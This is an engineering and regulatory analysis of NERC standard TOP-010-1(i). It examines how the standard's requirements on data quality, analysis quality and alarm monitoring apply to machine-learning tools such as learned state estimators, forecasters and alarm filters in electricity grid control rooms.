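# TOP-010 and machine-learning tools in grid control rooms: data quality, analysis quality and alarm monitoring

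## The control-room tools and the reason for the rule

TOP-010-1(i) is a mandatory reliability standard for organisations that run the high-voltage electricity grid in North America. It requires them to show control-room staff the quality of the incoming data and of the analysis based on them, and to alert staff when the software that raises alarms has failed. Control rooms have long relied on programs that solve the physical equations of the network. Grid operators now also use or test machine-learning tools, which engineers fit to data, such as neural networks that forecast demand. These tools can be wrong without showing any fault, which makes it harder to decide what a quality warning should be based on.

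### From a substation meter to an operator's decision

Measuring the power flowing through a transmission line starts in the substation, where instrument transformers scale the line's voltage and current down to levels a meter can handle. The meter computes the flow in megawatts (MW), and a small computer on site sends the value over a communications link to the control centre. Engineers call this remote measurement telemetry. At the control centre, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system stores and displays the value. It may also attach a quality flag, which marks the value as stale, out of range, manually entered or otherwise suspect.

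The same link carries the positions of circuit breakers. A program called the topology processor uses these to work out which lines, transformers and generators connect to which bus, a node of the network where equipment joins. The state estimator then combines this map with all the available measurements to compute the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. Measurements are noisy, some are missing, and readings from neighbouring meters are rarely fully consistent, so the estimator searches for the set of voltages that fits them best. Those voltages determine every flow in the network, so the estimator can produce a corrected value for the metered line and estimates for lines without a meter.

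Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and computes what would happen if a given line, transformer or generator dropped out. Suppose line A carries 400 MW against a limit of 500 MW, and line B, which runs parallel to it, carries 300 MW. If B failed and 40% of its flow shifted to A, A would carry 400 + 0.4 × 300 = 520 MW. Nothing is overloaded yet, but losing B would overload A. The alarm processor, the software that turns real-time data into alarms an operator sees or hears, alerts the System Operator to this risk. The System Operator is the certified person who monitors and directs the grid in real time, and can have a generator change its output, reroute power by switching equipment or, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

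Suppose that A's meter froze earlier in the day at 340 MW and that the estimator used that reading. The computed flow after the loss of B would then be 460 MW, no alarm would sound, and the System Operator would have no reason to act. Readings from nearby meters would usually conflict with the frozen one, and detecting such conflicts is a large part of a state estimator's purpose. If they do not conflict, the only sign of the bad reading is the absence of an alarm.

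### Who must follow the rule, and who writes it

North American standards divide the work among three kinds of organisation, and one company may fill more than one role. A Transmission Operator runs the transmission system in its area. A Balancing Authority keeps generation, demand and exchanges with its neighbours in balance and supports the grid's frequency. A Reliability Coordinator oversees a wide region and monitors the regions next to it.

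Transmission Operators and Reliability Coordinators must each ensure that a Real-time Assessment is done at least every 30 minutes. The assessment covers present grid conditions and conditions after a possible equipment loss. An organisation may buy it from a third party. Balancing Authorities also have monitoring and analysis duties, but they are not subject to the 30-minute rule. TOP-010 applies to Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities, and a companion standard, IRO-018, puts matching duties on Reliability Coordinators.

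The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops these standards, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them. The *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2016), which submitted TOP-010-1 and IRO-018-1 to FERC, describes these roles. Congress created the system in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, FERC certified NERC as the standard-setting body in July 2006, and the first standards became mandatory in 2007. Industry stakeholders vote on a draft, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC decides whether to approve it. FERC can also order NERC to submit a new standard or change an existing one.

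### Two blackouts and a decision not to prescribe tools

TOP-010 has its origins in the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off more than 61,800 MW of demand in the northeastern United States and Ontario. The joint American and Canadian investigation found that inadequate situational awareness was a key cause. Engineers use this term to mean that operators have accurate information about the current state of the system and the likely effects of the next failure, in a form they can grasp quickly. In a 2009 account of the project's background, NERC traced the loss of awareness to failed control computers and alarm systems, incomplete sets of tools, and network analysis programs that had not received correct data.

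The investigators recommended that NERC evaluate and adopt better real-time tools, and in 2004 NERC set up the Real-time Tools Best Practices Task Force to do so. The task force spent three years gathering facts. NERC's *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations, Final Report* (2008) is based on what it describes as the most comprehensive survey of industry practice up to then. It recommended requiring telemetry systems, the topology processor, the state estimator, contingency analysis and alarm tools, and setting a minimum availability for the alarm tools.

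FERC had meanwhile taken a slightly different approach in Order No. 693, which approved the first 83 mandatory standards. It directed NERC to require a minimum set of tools for Reliability Coordinators and a minimum set of analytical tools for real-time operations. It also asked for periodic analysis of voltage stability. FERC said it wanted NERC to identify capabilities rather than products, since a given product could become obsolete.

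NERC's Project 2009-02 had to settle the matter, and its participants leaned towards FERC's reading early on. NERC's *RTBPSSG Meeting Notes* (2009) record concerns that small organisations lacked the staff to keep network models up to date and that hard requirements would leave no room for future tools. The group chose to emphasise functionality and to name no specific tools. A first round of consultation brought 42 sets of comments from over 60 companies. In response, the drafting team repeated that the project was about capabilities that organisations must have, not about tools in general (NERC, 2010).

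NERC paused the project in early 2011 to work on other standards. On 8 September that year, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line set off cascading outages that affected 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. Poor planning was a major cause, but the investigators also found weaknesses in how organisations monitored their systems and prepared for the next failure. They recommended that operators' real-time tools be adequate, operational and run often enough.

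When work resumed in 2015, other standards already required real-time monitoring and the 30-minute assessment, but they did not address whether operators would know that a tool was giving them poor information, or none. The drafting team wrote the new standards to fill that gap. As NERC told FERC, the new standards are technology-neutral and require organisations to be aware of the quality of the monitoring and analysis they already perform, without adding any new duty to monitor or analyse. NERC also argued that existing standards already met the voltage-stability directive.

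The rule covers the quality of analysis without naming the state estimator, which avoids a possible argument among lawyers and auditors over whether a neural network counts as one. However, each organisation has to work out for itself what good quality means for a tool that the drafters did not describe.

### Where learned tools enter the chain

The evidence of actual use is strongest for forecasting. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, runs two machine-learning forecasting tools on real-time operational data. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes forecasts that update every hour and extend two hours, a day and a week ahead, with the two-hour forecast in five-minute steps. The main forecast averages several models, most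 of them built from decision trees, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather.

MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, said its machine-learning risk predictor needed improvement after six missed calls, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* (2026). The American Public Power Association reported that MISO also plans to use AI to "detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions".

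The evidence on wind and solar power is broader but less exact. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a technical brochure from the international association of power-system engineers, draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The brochure covers five applications chosen for their maturity and the sector's interest in them, including renewable energy forecasting, alarm management and the assessment of grid security. However, the survey dates from late 2022 and early 2023, and it asked about applications under consideration as well as those in use, so an application's inclusion does not prove that a control room depends on it.

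Good test results do not guarantee that a control room will use a tool either. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, tried a machine-learning model to forecast its power exchanges with neighbouring grids. The model performed exceptionally well on certain interfaces, and PJM planned to put it into production. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that PJM then ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. PJM also tested an algorithm that proposes which customers to disconnect in an emergency, and concluded in internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it was sent out.

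Most of the work closer to the centre of the chain is still at the research or proposal stage. According to the trade magazine POWER, the German government funds a project in which a research centre and five grid operators work on automated grid modelling and state estimation. ERCOT says its present optimisation is so slow that it has to limit the number of contingency cases it studies in real time. It lists machine learning as a possible way to study more cases, and also as a possible way to flag telemetry that does not match its source's usual behaviour. ERCOT calls its assessments of these ideas preliminary.

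Brookhaven National Laboratory has gone further with learned models of the grid, but its GridSearch system is a planning tool that screens possible connection points for data centres and other large loads. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports the laboratory's claim that studies which now take months or years could run in minutes, up to a thousand times faster. A planner who gets a doubtful result can rerun the case with a slower program, which a System Operator facing an overload has much less time to do.

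Tools for alarm triage, the sorting of alarms by importance, are somewhere between laboratory research and control-room use. The Electric Power Research Institute has made a tool named aLLarMa available for testing. It answers plain-English questions about alarm and network data and ranks critical alarms, and EPRI (2026) presents faster decisions as its main benefit. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes a comparable tool from a national laboratory, SEA-IT, which is funded by the Department of Energy and runs its AI model on local computers. Neither source documents a control room that relies on the tool it describes for live alarms.

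Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

### What makes an error silent

A conventional state estimator starts from a guess at the voltages and angles, computes the measurements the guess implies, compares them with the real ones and adjusts the guess. It repeats this until the largest adjustment falls below a set tolerance. Sometimes the adjustments never become that small, perhaps because a breaker position is wrong or too many measurements are missing. The program then reaches its limit on rounds and reports that it has not converged, so the System Operator knows the tool has failed.

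A trained network has no such stopping test. It computes y = f(z), where z is the list of measurements and f is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, run once, with coefficients set by training. Given frozen readings, or a grid layout that never occurred in the training data, it still returns a full set of voltages just as quickly. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven, praises the speed of models that learn the relationship directly, compared with programs that solve each case iteratively. Iteration makes the older programs slower, but it also allows them to fail visibly.

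A silent error is a wrong output that arrives on time, in the right format and without a warning. Conventional solvers can make silent errors too, by converging on a wrong answer when the bad data happen to agree with one another. Such errors also occur outside the estimator. Most pricing anomalies in ERCOT's market came from erroneous input to the program that dispatches generators, and the present rule-based checks could miss some of them for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a partly learned detector to find them sooner. Still, a conventional solver has at least one built-in alarm, non-convergence, while a plain neural network has none until engineers add one.

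A silent error can also occur when every meter is working. Walter and colleagues describe how a model degrades as conditions move away from its training data. They give the example of spring 2020, when pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by 10.4% on average. A forecast that still followed the old pattern would have been about 11.6% above the actual peak (1 ÷ 0.896 ≈ 1.116), even with valid inputs. That change was abrupt and everyone knew its cause. Slower drift is harder to handle because performance declines gradually, and staff have to judge when to retrain the model or switch to a backup system.

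## What TOP-010 requires and which learned tools it reaches

TOP-010-1(i) has separate requirements for data quality and analysis quality. A demand forecast that is wrong because a meter was stuck on one reading therefore raises a different compliance question from a forecast that is wrong despite valid readings, as could have happened when lockdowns changed demand in spring 2020. Whether these requirements apply also depends on what kind of organisation runs the tool and how its staff use the output.

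### The four requirements

NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors for Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* (2016) reproduces both standards in full. Requirements R1, R2 and R3 of TOP-010-1(i) each oblige an organisation to implement a written process that includes criteria for evaluating quality, provisions to indicate that quality to staff, and actions to address quality problems. R4 instead requires an alarm process monitor, which notifies System Operators when the alarm processor has failed.

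| Requirement | Who must comply | What it covers | Twin in IRO-018-1(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Transmission Operators | Quality of the data needed for real-time monitoring and Real-time Assessments | R1 |
| R2 | Balancing Authorities | Quality of the data needed for analysis functions and real-time monitoring | None |
| R3 | Transmission Operators | Quality of the analysis used in Real-time Assessments | R2 |
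| R4 | Transmission Operators and Balancing Authorities | Notification that the alarm processor has failed | R3 |

The corresponding requirements in NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, IRO-018-1(i), differ only in the name of the organisation, so what follows about R1, R3 and R4 also applies to Reliability Coordinators.

The written process can take either of two forms defined in NERC's glossary. An Operating Process sets out general steps and may include options that depend on conditions at the time. An Operating Procedure lists specific steps that staff in named positions carry out in order. For a learned tool, a fixed sequence of steps suits a failure that staff can recognise at once, while a doubtful result may call for judgement about which other tool to trust.

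The frozen meter on line A illustrates the three parts of R1. A Transmission Operator could set a criterion that a flow reading is stale if it has not updated for two minutes. The display could show stale readings in a different colour. If the stale reading affected the Real-time Assessment, staff could take one of the actions NERC lists as examples, such as contacting the meter's owner, switching to another source or entering a value by hand. If it did not, the organisation could handle it under its ordinary practices. R1 requires criteria and indicators for all the data needed for monitoring, but it requires action only on problems that affect the assessment.

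R1 and R2 require the organisation to indicate data quality "to the System Operator", but the matching part of R3 does not specify who must see the indication of analysis quality. NERC explained in its petition that the audience is operating personnel, which includes staff who support real-time operations as well as System Operators. A Transmission Operator could therefore argue that a warning about its state estimator complies with R3 even if it appears only on a support engineer's screen. The engineer may understand the warning better, but the System Operator has to decide within minutes whether to act on the result.

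### What counts as a Real-time Assessment

What R3 covers depends on the definition of a Real-time Assessment. The version in NERC's petition requires the assessment to reflect applicable inputs, including but not limited to load, generation output, transmission and generator outages, exchanges with neighbours, equipment ratings, identified phase-angle limits and the known status of protection systems.

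Whether R3 covers a tool depends on how staff use it, whatever the technology. A neural network is covered if its output contributes to the assessment, but a conventional solver is not if staff use it only for next year's planning studies. The definition allows a Transmission Operator to buy the analysis from a vendor, but R3 still applies to the quality of any analysis used in the Transmission Operator's assessments. A Transmission Operator that buys a learned tool therefore still needs criteria for judging its results, even if the vendor will not disclose how the model works.

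### Criteria that assume an equation solver

Each organisation writes its own criteria. For analysis, NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives solution tolerances, mismatches with real-time data and convergence as examples. The petition adds how many of the potential contingencies were analysed. In December 2019 NERC began moving such guidance out of the standards and into separate documents, without changing any enforceable element. An organisation can choose other criteria, and one that uses a learned tool would probably have to.

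Convergence and solution tolerance do not apply to a plain neural network, which has no stopping test. An engineer could use the model's average error on test data instead, but that figure summarizes past cases. It would not change during a storm that had split the grid in a way absent from the model's training data.

Counting completed contingencies works for a solver because a solver can run out of time or fail on individual cases. If it completes 1,940 of the 2,000 contingencies on a Transmission Operator's list, it scores 97%, and staff know that 60 possible failures remain unchecked. A learned model that returns an answer for all 2,000 would score 100%, even if more than 60 of its answers were wrong and the assessment was less reliable than the solver's.

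Mismatch with real-time data is the only example that applies reasonably well to learned tools. Engineers can compute power flows from the voltages that a learned state estimator returns and compare them with meter readings. The comparison is less useful for other tools. Engineers can't check a two-hour forecast until two hours have passed, and most of the failures that contingency analysis considers never happen, so there are no measurements to compare with its results.

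The standard is technology-neutral, and its technical rationale does not mention machine learning. R3 sets no minimum accuracy for any tool, so a Transmission Operator could write a criterion that rates an analysis as good if the model has returned a result in the past five minutes. An auditor could reasonably object that this measures availability rather than quality, but would have no threshold in the standard to cite.

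Under the rationale, the written process must also make clear to staff how to tell which data affect the quality of the assessment, so that they can act in time. This may be difficult with a plain neural network. With a conventional estimator, an engineer can remove a suspect reading, solve again and see what changes. A plain neural network needs the same list of inputs on every run, so the engineer would have to substitute a value for the suspect reading, and the substitute could distort the result.

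### From "resolve" to "address"

The drafting team first used a stronger verb for the third part of the pattern. The second draft of the standard, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2015), still referred to actions that "resolve" data-quality issues. By then the team had narrowed the duty on analysis, clarifying that it required action only on problems affecting the organisation's Real-time Assessments, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2015).

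In February 2016 the team replaced "resolve" with "address" in R1, R2 and R3, and in both matching requirements of IRO-018-1. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) describes the change as clarifying and non-substantive. NERC later told FERC that an organisation may have limited ability to correct bad data from a third party. This is a good reason for the change in R1 and R2, since a Transmission Operator cannot repair a neighbour's meter, but it is less convincing for R3, because the operator usually chose the tool and can replace it.

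The difference matters for a learned tool. When a neural network fails because the grid's layout has changed, a lasting repair may require new training data, retraining and testing. Staff cannot finish that before the next assessment, which is due within 30 minutes. Under "address", they can switch to a conventional estimator and repair the model later, which is probably the safest course. But R3 sets no deadline for that repair, so an organisation could switch estimators for the same fault every week and never retrain the model.

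### Four learned tools against the text

The clearest gap is that no requirement covers the quality of a Balancing Authority's load forecast. Suppose a neural network predicts demand two hours ahead from recent demand readings and weather data. R2 does not define "analysis functions", but if the forecast is one, the Balancing Authority must have criteria for the real-time data the model needs, indicate the quality of those data to the System Operator and act when poor data affect the forecast. An error of about 11.6%, as in the pandemic example, would be 2,320 MW on a system with 20,000 MW of demand, and R2 would not require anyone to notice it if the readings were valid.

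The gap exists because NERC attached the analysis-quality duty to Real-time Assessments, which Balancing Authorities do not have to perform, although R2 refers to the analysis they carry out. Other standards require a Balancing Authority to monitor its area to keep supply and demand in balance, so a poor forecast could still lead to a violation of those standards. But they deal with the balance itself and would not give the System Operator advance notice that a forecast had become unreliable. The gap matters because the evidence that control rooms already use learned tools is strongest for forecasting.

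The same forecast can fall within scope again if a Transmission Operator uses it. Load is one of the inputs that a Real-time Assessment must reflect where applicable. A Transmission Operator that used the Balancing Authority's predicted load in its assessment would have to treat the prediction as data under R1, as part of its analysis under R3, or as both. NERC's *Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection*, version 7 of the neighbouring standard TOP-003, provides for criteria on the availability and accuracy of the data that a Transmission Operator requests. The Transmission Operator could therefore set an accuracy target in advance for a forecast that TOP-010 does not require the Balancing Authority to evaluate.

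A Transmission Operator's learned state estimator is a much simpler case. NERC names state estimation first among its examples of analysis used in Real-time Assessments, and R3 applies in full if the assessment uses the result. R1 covers the measurements that go into the model. R3 would not apply if a Transmission Operator ran a neural network alongside its conventional estimator for a trial year and discarded the output. If it kept the neural network as a backup for when the conventional estimator failed to converge, R3 would apply whenever the backup took over. At those times, measurements are also likely to be missing or the map of the grid wrong, so the Transmission Operator would need its quality criteria most when it had just lost the conventional estimator's results, its main point of comparison.

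A contingency screener is a model that quickly ranks possible equipment failures and sends only those it ranks as most serious to a full solver. ERCOT's interest in using machine learning to study more cases points towards tools of this type. R3 covers the screener if the Real-time Assessment relies on its selection, but convergence checks don't cover the contingencies it leaves out. Suppose three of 2,000 contingencies would cause an overload, and the screener sends 100 to the solver, including only two of those three. If the solver converges on all 100, every convergence check passes and the System Operator receives no alarm about the third.

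Counting contingencies, as NERC suggests, would not establish whether that analysis was good. The Transmission Operator could report that it had analysed 100 of the 100 selected contingencies, 100 of the 2,000 on the list, or all 2,000 because the learned model had ranked each of them. Only the second figure shows how much of the work depended on the model. None of the three would reveal a contingency the model had missed. Detecting that would take a separate check, such as running a random sample of the rejected contingencies through the solver.

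The alarm filter is the hardest case because whether TOP-010 covers it depends on the meaning of "failure". A learned model that hides alarms it classifies as unimportant might hide a critical one. R4 requires a notification "when a failure of its Real-time monitoring alarm processor has occurred". If the filter is part of the alarm processor, hiding a critical alarm could count as such a failure. NERC's petition supports this broad reading by describing the purpose of R4 as making operators aware when key alarm tools are not performing as intended.

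The rest of the evidence favours a narrower reading. The petition also refers to the unplanned loss of alarm capabilities. NERC's technical rationale addresses a stall of the alarm processor, and its example monitors mainly check that a program is still running. A filter that hides the wrong alarm but otherwise runs normally has not stalled. R1 and R2 would cover the quality of the data the filter receives, but R3 would apply only if the filter's output formed part of the analysis in a Real-time Assessment. An auditor seems more likely to adopt the narrow reading, under which a Transmission Operator could comply with all four requirements and still have no warning that its filter was suppressing critical alarms.

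### Evidence and severity

NERC and its regional entities check compliance. For R1, R2 and R3, the standard suggests keeping the written process and proof that staff used it, such as dated operator logs, checklists and voice recordings, as evidence. For R4, the examples are operator logs, computer printouts and system specifications.

NERC drafted audit worksheets for IRO-018-1 in September 2015 and for TOP-010-1 in December 2015, while the standards were still under development. For data quality, an auditor using either draft would request the process or procedure and evidence of its implementation, with the title, date and relevant pages of each document. The auditor would learn from these documents whether a criterion existed and whether staff had applied it. The auditor would also need test results and records of the model's later errors to find out whether that criterion could detect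 a wrong answer from a neural network.

Severity levels follow the same approach. For R1, R2 and R3, a process that lacks one of its three parts is a moderate violation, and one that lacks two is a high violation. Lacking all three, or not implementing a process, is a severe violation. A weak criterion therefore counts the same as a strong one unless the auditor decides that it is not a quality criterion. R4 comes closer to testing performance. Having no alarm process monitor is a severe violation, and having one that did not notify System Operators of an actual failure is a high violation.

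The rules on keeping evidence are poorly suited to learned tools. Organisations must keep evidence for R1, R2 and R4 for the current calendar year and the previous one, except for operator logs and voice recordings, which they must keep for at least 90 days. For R3 the period is a rolling 30 days. This limits the volume of records, since a Transmission Operator that performs an assessment every 30 minutes would complete 48 × 30 = 1,440 of them in that time. However, some pricing errors in ERCOT's market could go unnoticed for more than six months. If a model drifted slowly over a season, the records of its early results might no longer exist when someone discovered the problem. An auditor can ask for other evidence covering the whole period since the last audit, and an organisation found in violation must keep the relevant records at least until it has completed the remedy, but neither rule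 restores records that have already been deleted.

### What FERC changed in September 2016

Each requirement also has a violation risk factor, which rates how much harm a violation could do to the grid and helps determine any penalty. A high rating means a violation could create an unacceptable risk of instability, separation of the grid into parts or cascading failures. A medium rating means a violation could directly affect the grid, or the ability to monitor and control it, but is unlikely to have those consequences.

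NERC proposed a medium rating for every requirement in both standards. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), issued on 22 September, approved the standards but directed NERC to raise the rating to high for the three data-quality requirements, R1 and R2 of TOP-010-1 and R1 of IRO-018-1. FERC was not persuaded that poor data were unlikely to lead to cascading failures, since the investigation of the 2003 blackout had named the lack of effective real-time diagnostic support as one of four groups of causes. The requirements to monitor the grid and perform Real-time Assessments also already had high ratings, and FERC considered it inconsistent to give a lower rating to requirements meant to ensure the accuracy of the data those activities use.

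NERC had pointed to medium ratings in other standards. FERC rejected the comparison because some of those requirements concerned data formats and similar arrangements, while another only required organisations to notify others of an outage. R1 and R2 go further by requiring a process for evaluating the data that real-time work depends on.

R3 and R4 kept their medium ratings. FERC's argument from consistency seems to apply to R3 as well, because a Real-time Assessment depends on sound analysis as much as on sound data, but the order does not extend it to R3. The difference in ratings may not matter much for a conventional estimator, because many of its bad results come from bad measurements or a wrong breaker position. But a learned tool can fail on perfect data, and that failure comes under R3, which has the lower rating.

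NERC's board approved the new ratings on 2 November 2016, and FERC accepted them by letter on 14 December. The suffix "(i)" in the names of both standards marks this revision. British Columbia adopted the earlier text. Its edition of NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* became mandatory on 1 October 2020. All its ratings are medium, and the province's utilities commission enforces it.

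### The version in force in late 2026

The standards were to take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter beginning at least 18 months after FERC approved them, which works out at 1 April 2018. An early version of NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2015) also barred TOP-010-1 from taking effect before TOP-003-3, the standard under which organisations specify and obtain the data in question.

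TOP-010-1(i) still appears to be the current version, with no sign of a project to amend it. Mali (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, a briefing for PJM's system operations subcommittee dated 2 September, lists current NERC projects and 12 that NERC's Standards Committee discontinued in August. None names TOP-010, but the list is a selection for PJM's members and is not complete. The briefing does mention artificial intelligence, but as a source of electricity demand. NERC is drafting three standards for large computing sites, including those that train AI models.

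A revision of TOP-003 could widen the practical scope of TOP-010 without changing its text. According to Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, NERC is drafting TOP-003-9 as part of work to bring solar, wind and battery plants that connect through inverters more fully into operational assessments and real-time monitoring. R1 and R2 of TOP-010 apply to the data an organisation needs for its real-time work, which it identifies under TOP-003. If the new version adds data from inverter-based plants, the quality duties in TOP-010 should cover those data too.

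NERC is also changing how it writes standards. Its board accepted a task force's recommendations in February 2026, and an initial ballot on the new procedures is due to run from 16 to 26 October. The Standards Committee intends to reconsider the discontinued projects under the new system, and a proposal to extend R3 to Balancing Authorities would have to compete with them for priority. Mali also lists a NERC workshop on 7 and 8 October with a panel on how organisations develop their Real-time Assessment tools.

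## Data quality flags and what a learned model does with them

The four kinds of quality flag mark readings that are out of range, stale, manually entered or otherwise suspect. They match the data problems that NERC's technical rationale gives as examples for R1 and R2. A learned tool often receives a reading without its flag.

### What triggers each flag

Many flags originate in the substation. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines them in IEC 61850, its standard for communication between substation devices. Each value has a validity mark, and when that mark is "questionable" or "invalid", more detailed flags can give the reason (IEC, 2020).

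In a range check, the device compares the reading with preset limits. In the standard's example, a 16-bit value can be as high as 65,535, but its permitted range is 0 to 40,000. A reading of 45,000 is out of range, and one above 65,535 overflows. The check catches a sensor that returns an impossible number, but it would miss line A's meter frozen at 340 MW, because 340 MW is an ordinary flow.

The device flags data as old if no update arrives within the allowed age, so a meter that keeps sending the same number on schedule passes the check. *Stale Data Detection*, an undated guide on a personal web page, covers this case and defines stale data as non-zero readings that have good quality flags but do not fluctuate as expected. It excludes zeros because an idle line normally reads zero for long periods.

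An operator can intervene manually by blocking updates or substituting another value. When an operator blocks updates, for instance before switching off an input's power supply, the device keeps the last reading and sets both a "blocked" flag and the old-data flag. Substituting a value changes the recorded source. Neither intervention proves that the value is wrong, since a value that someone has just confirmed by telephone may be better than the telemetry.

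The "otherwise suspect" group includes equipment failures, instruments out of calibration and breaker signals that flip back and forth too quickly. Control centres can add their own checks. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017) provide for an alarm when the flows into and out of a bus differ by more than 5 MW or 5% of the largest line rating there, whichever is greater. If line A's 500 MW limit is the largest rating at its bus, the threshold is 25 MW. A meter stuck at 340 MW while the true flow is 400 MW would leave a 60 MW gap and trigger the alarm, but the alarm would not identify which meter was wrong.

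### Where a flag can get lost

The first weak point is the device. Under IEC 61850, a quality flag has the value "false" both when the device ran the check and found no fault and when it does not support the check, because "false" is the default.

Quality flags can also lose information when they are translated between systems, because substation devices, SCADA systems and the links between control centres use different sets of codes. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2013) maps the codes of several standards onto one another and documents what may be lost.

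According to ERCOT's (2022) handbook for ICCP, the link between control centres, a sender marks a reading HELD if staff have taken the point out of service and SUSPECT if it is old or doubtful. ERCOT's SCADA system translates both codes into OLD, so that code no longer shows whether someone acted deliberately or the telemetry failed. A separate code for the value's source can still show that an operator replaced it, but some senders' systems label every value as telemetered, even those that staff always type in. ERCOT corrects for this where its own database lists the point as normally manual, but the correction would not catch a temporary override of a normally metered point.

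ERCOT also requires a calculated value to carry a flag if any of its inputs has one. The convention is looser for state estimates, which the sender normally marks valid. ERCOT takes SUSPECT to mean that the estimator failed to produce a trustworthy result. This is reasonable for a conventional estimator, but a plain neural network never returns a failure, so under this convention its estimates would always be marked valid.

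Phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure voltage magnitude and angle against a common clock, have had a similar problem. PJM (2015) mentioned flags for individual data points, rather than for a whole PMU, as a possible future change to the relevant standard. It also recommended consistently flagging modified data so that recipients would not unknowingly use altered values.

Even a correct flag can lead to a worse result. PJM (2020) summarises a case where suspect readings on a primary ICCP link caused a switch to the backup. An indexing error on the backup had changed the status of hundreds of devices, which split the modelled grid into isolated areas. The state estimator then stopped converging, which at least made the problem visible. The false statuses apparently carried no flag at first, since the estimator returned to the primary values once the backup points became suspect. NERC's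 *Loss of SE due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) recommends a dashboard that shows the values from every source next to the estimate and uses colour to highlight differences.

### From a flagged reading to a plain number

When a flag reaches the control centre, a conventional state estimator can use it. ERCOT considers the sender's quality codes when it sets the confidence factor for each measurement. It treats valid and manual readings as good. Other codes lower the confidence factor, so readings with those codes have less influence on the solution.

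A typical machine-learning pipeline has no equivalent step. It fills in missing values, often with the last reading or a historical average, and then normalises each input as (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the input's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose line A's flow had a mean of 380 MW and a standard deviation of 40 MW. The stale reading of 340 MW becomes −1, as a fresh one would. A missing reading replaced by the mean becomes 0, as a genuine reading of 380 MW would. The model receives only these numbers, so its output cannot reflect whether a reading was fresh, stale or missing.

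The pipeline may not detect that a value is missing. ERCOT requires senders to supply the last good value with a flagged telemetry point, so a program that checks only for blanks will find none. Faults can also come and go. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a partly completed switchover between firewalls that caused intermittent ICCP failures and data-quality problems. With such a fault, a model's inputs could be sound in one run and stale in the next, while its results looked equally current on the display.

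### Carrying the warning through the model

ERCOT's rule for calculated values, which flags the output whenever any input has a flag, works for a sum of five flows but would flag too many results if extended to learned tools with many inputs. If a model has 2,000 inputs, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a flag, about 86% of its results (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) would carry one, and operators would soon learn to ignore it.

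Engineers can instead give the model the flags as extra inputs. Each reading xᵢ is paired with a value mᵢ, which is 1 if the reading is flagged and 0 otherwise, and the model computes y = f(x, m). The training data has to include many cases with flagged and corrupted readings so that the model learns to rely on other inputs when a flag appears. This may make the output more accurate, but it does not provide a quality indicator, because the output is still a single number.

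Counting the flagged or filled-in inputs does provide one. The count is easy to audit and doesn't require access to the model's internals, which helps when a vendor supplies the model. But it treats every input as equally important.

A better score weights each flag by its possible effect on the result:

U = Σ |∂y/∂xᵢ| × uᵢ

The sum covers only the flagged inputs. The derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is the change in the output per unit change in input i, and uᵢ is a plausible error in that reading. For a stale reading, engineers can estimate uᵢ from how much the flow has usually changed over intervals as long as the time since the last update, so the score rises as the reading ages.

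For example, a learned tool with 200 inputs might estimate the flow on line A if line B fails. The true flow would be 520 MW, above the limit of 500 MW. The stale inputs could be ten minor meters or only line A's own meter.

| | Ten minor meters stale | Line A's meter stale |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
| Change in result per MW of error | 0.02 MW each | 0.9 MW |
| Plausible error in reading | 20 MW each | 60 MW |
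| Score U | 10 × 0.02 × 20 = 4 MW | 0.9 × 60 = 54 MW |

With the ten minor meters stale, the result stays within 4 MW of 520 MW and still shows the overload. With line A's meter frozen 60 MW too low, the tool returns 520 − 54 = 466 MW, which no longer shows the overload. A rule that withheld any result with more than 2% of inputs flagged would withhold the first result, which is still useful, and display the second, which is dangerous because it misses the overload.

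The derivative describes small changes, so it can mislead when the error is large. Engineers can check by rerunning the model with each flagged input at the top and bottom of its plausible range. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues, 2025) reports that its learned estimator takes about 0.9 milliseconds per estimate on a 118-bus grid and 19 milliseconds on a 2,000-bus grid. At those speeds, the 22 extra runs needed for eleven flagged inputs would take roughly 0.02 seconds on the smaller grid and 0.4 seconds on the larger one. These runs vary one input at a time, so they could still miss errors that matter only in combination.

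The score U also depends on how well the model has learned which inputs matter. If the model has learned to give an important meter little weight, a flag on that meter will barely raise U. U is also zero when every reading is valid but the overall pattern is unfamiliar, so detecting unfamiliar patterns requires a separate test.

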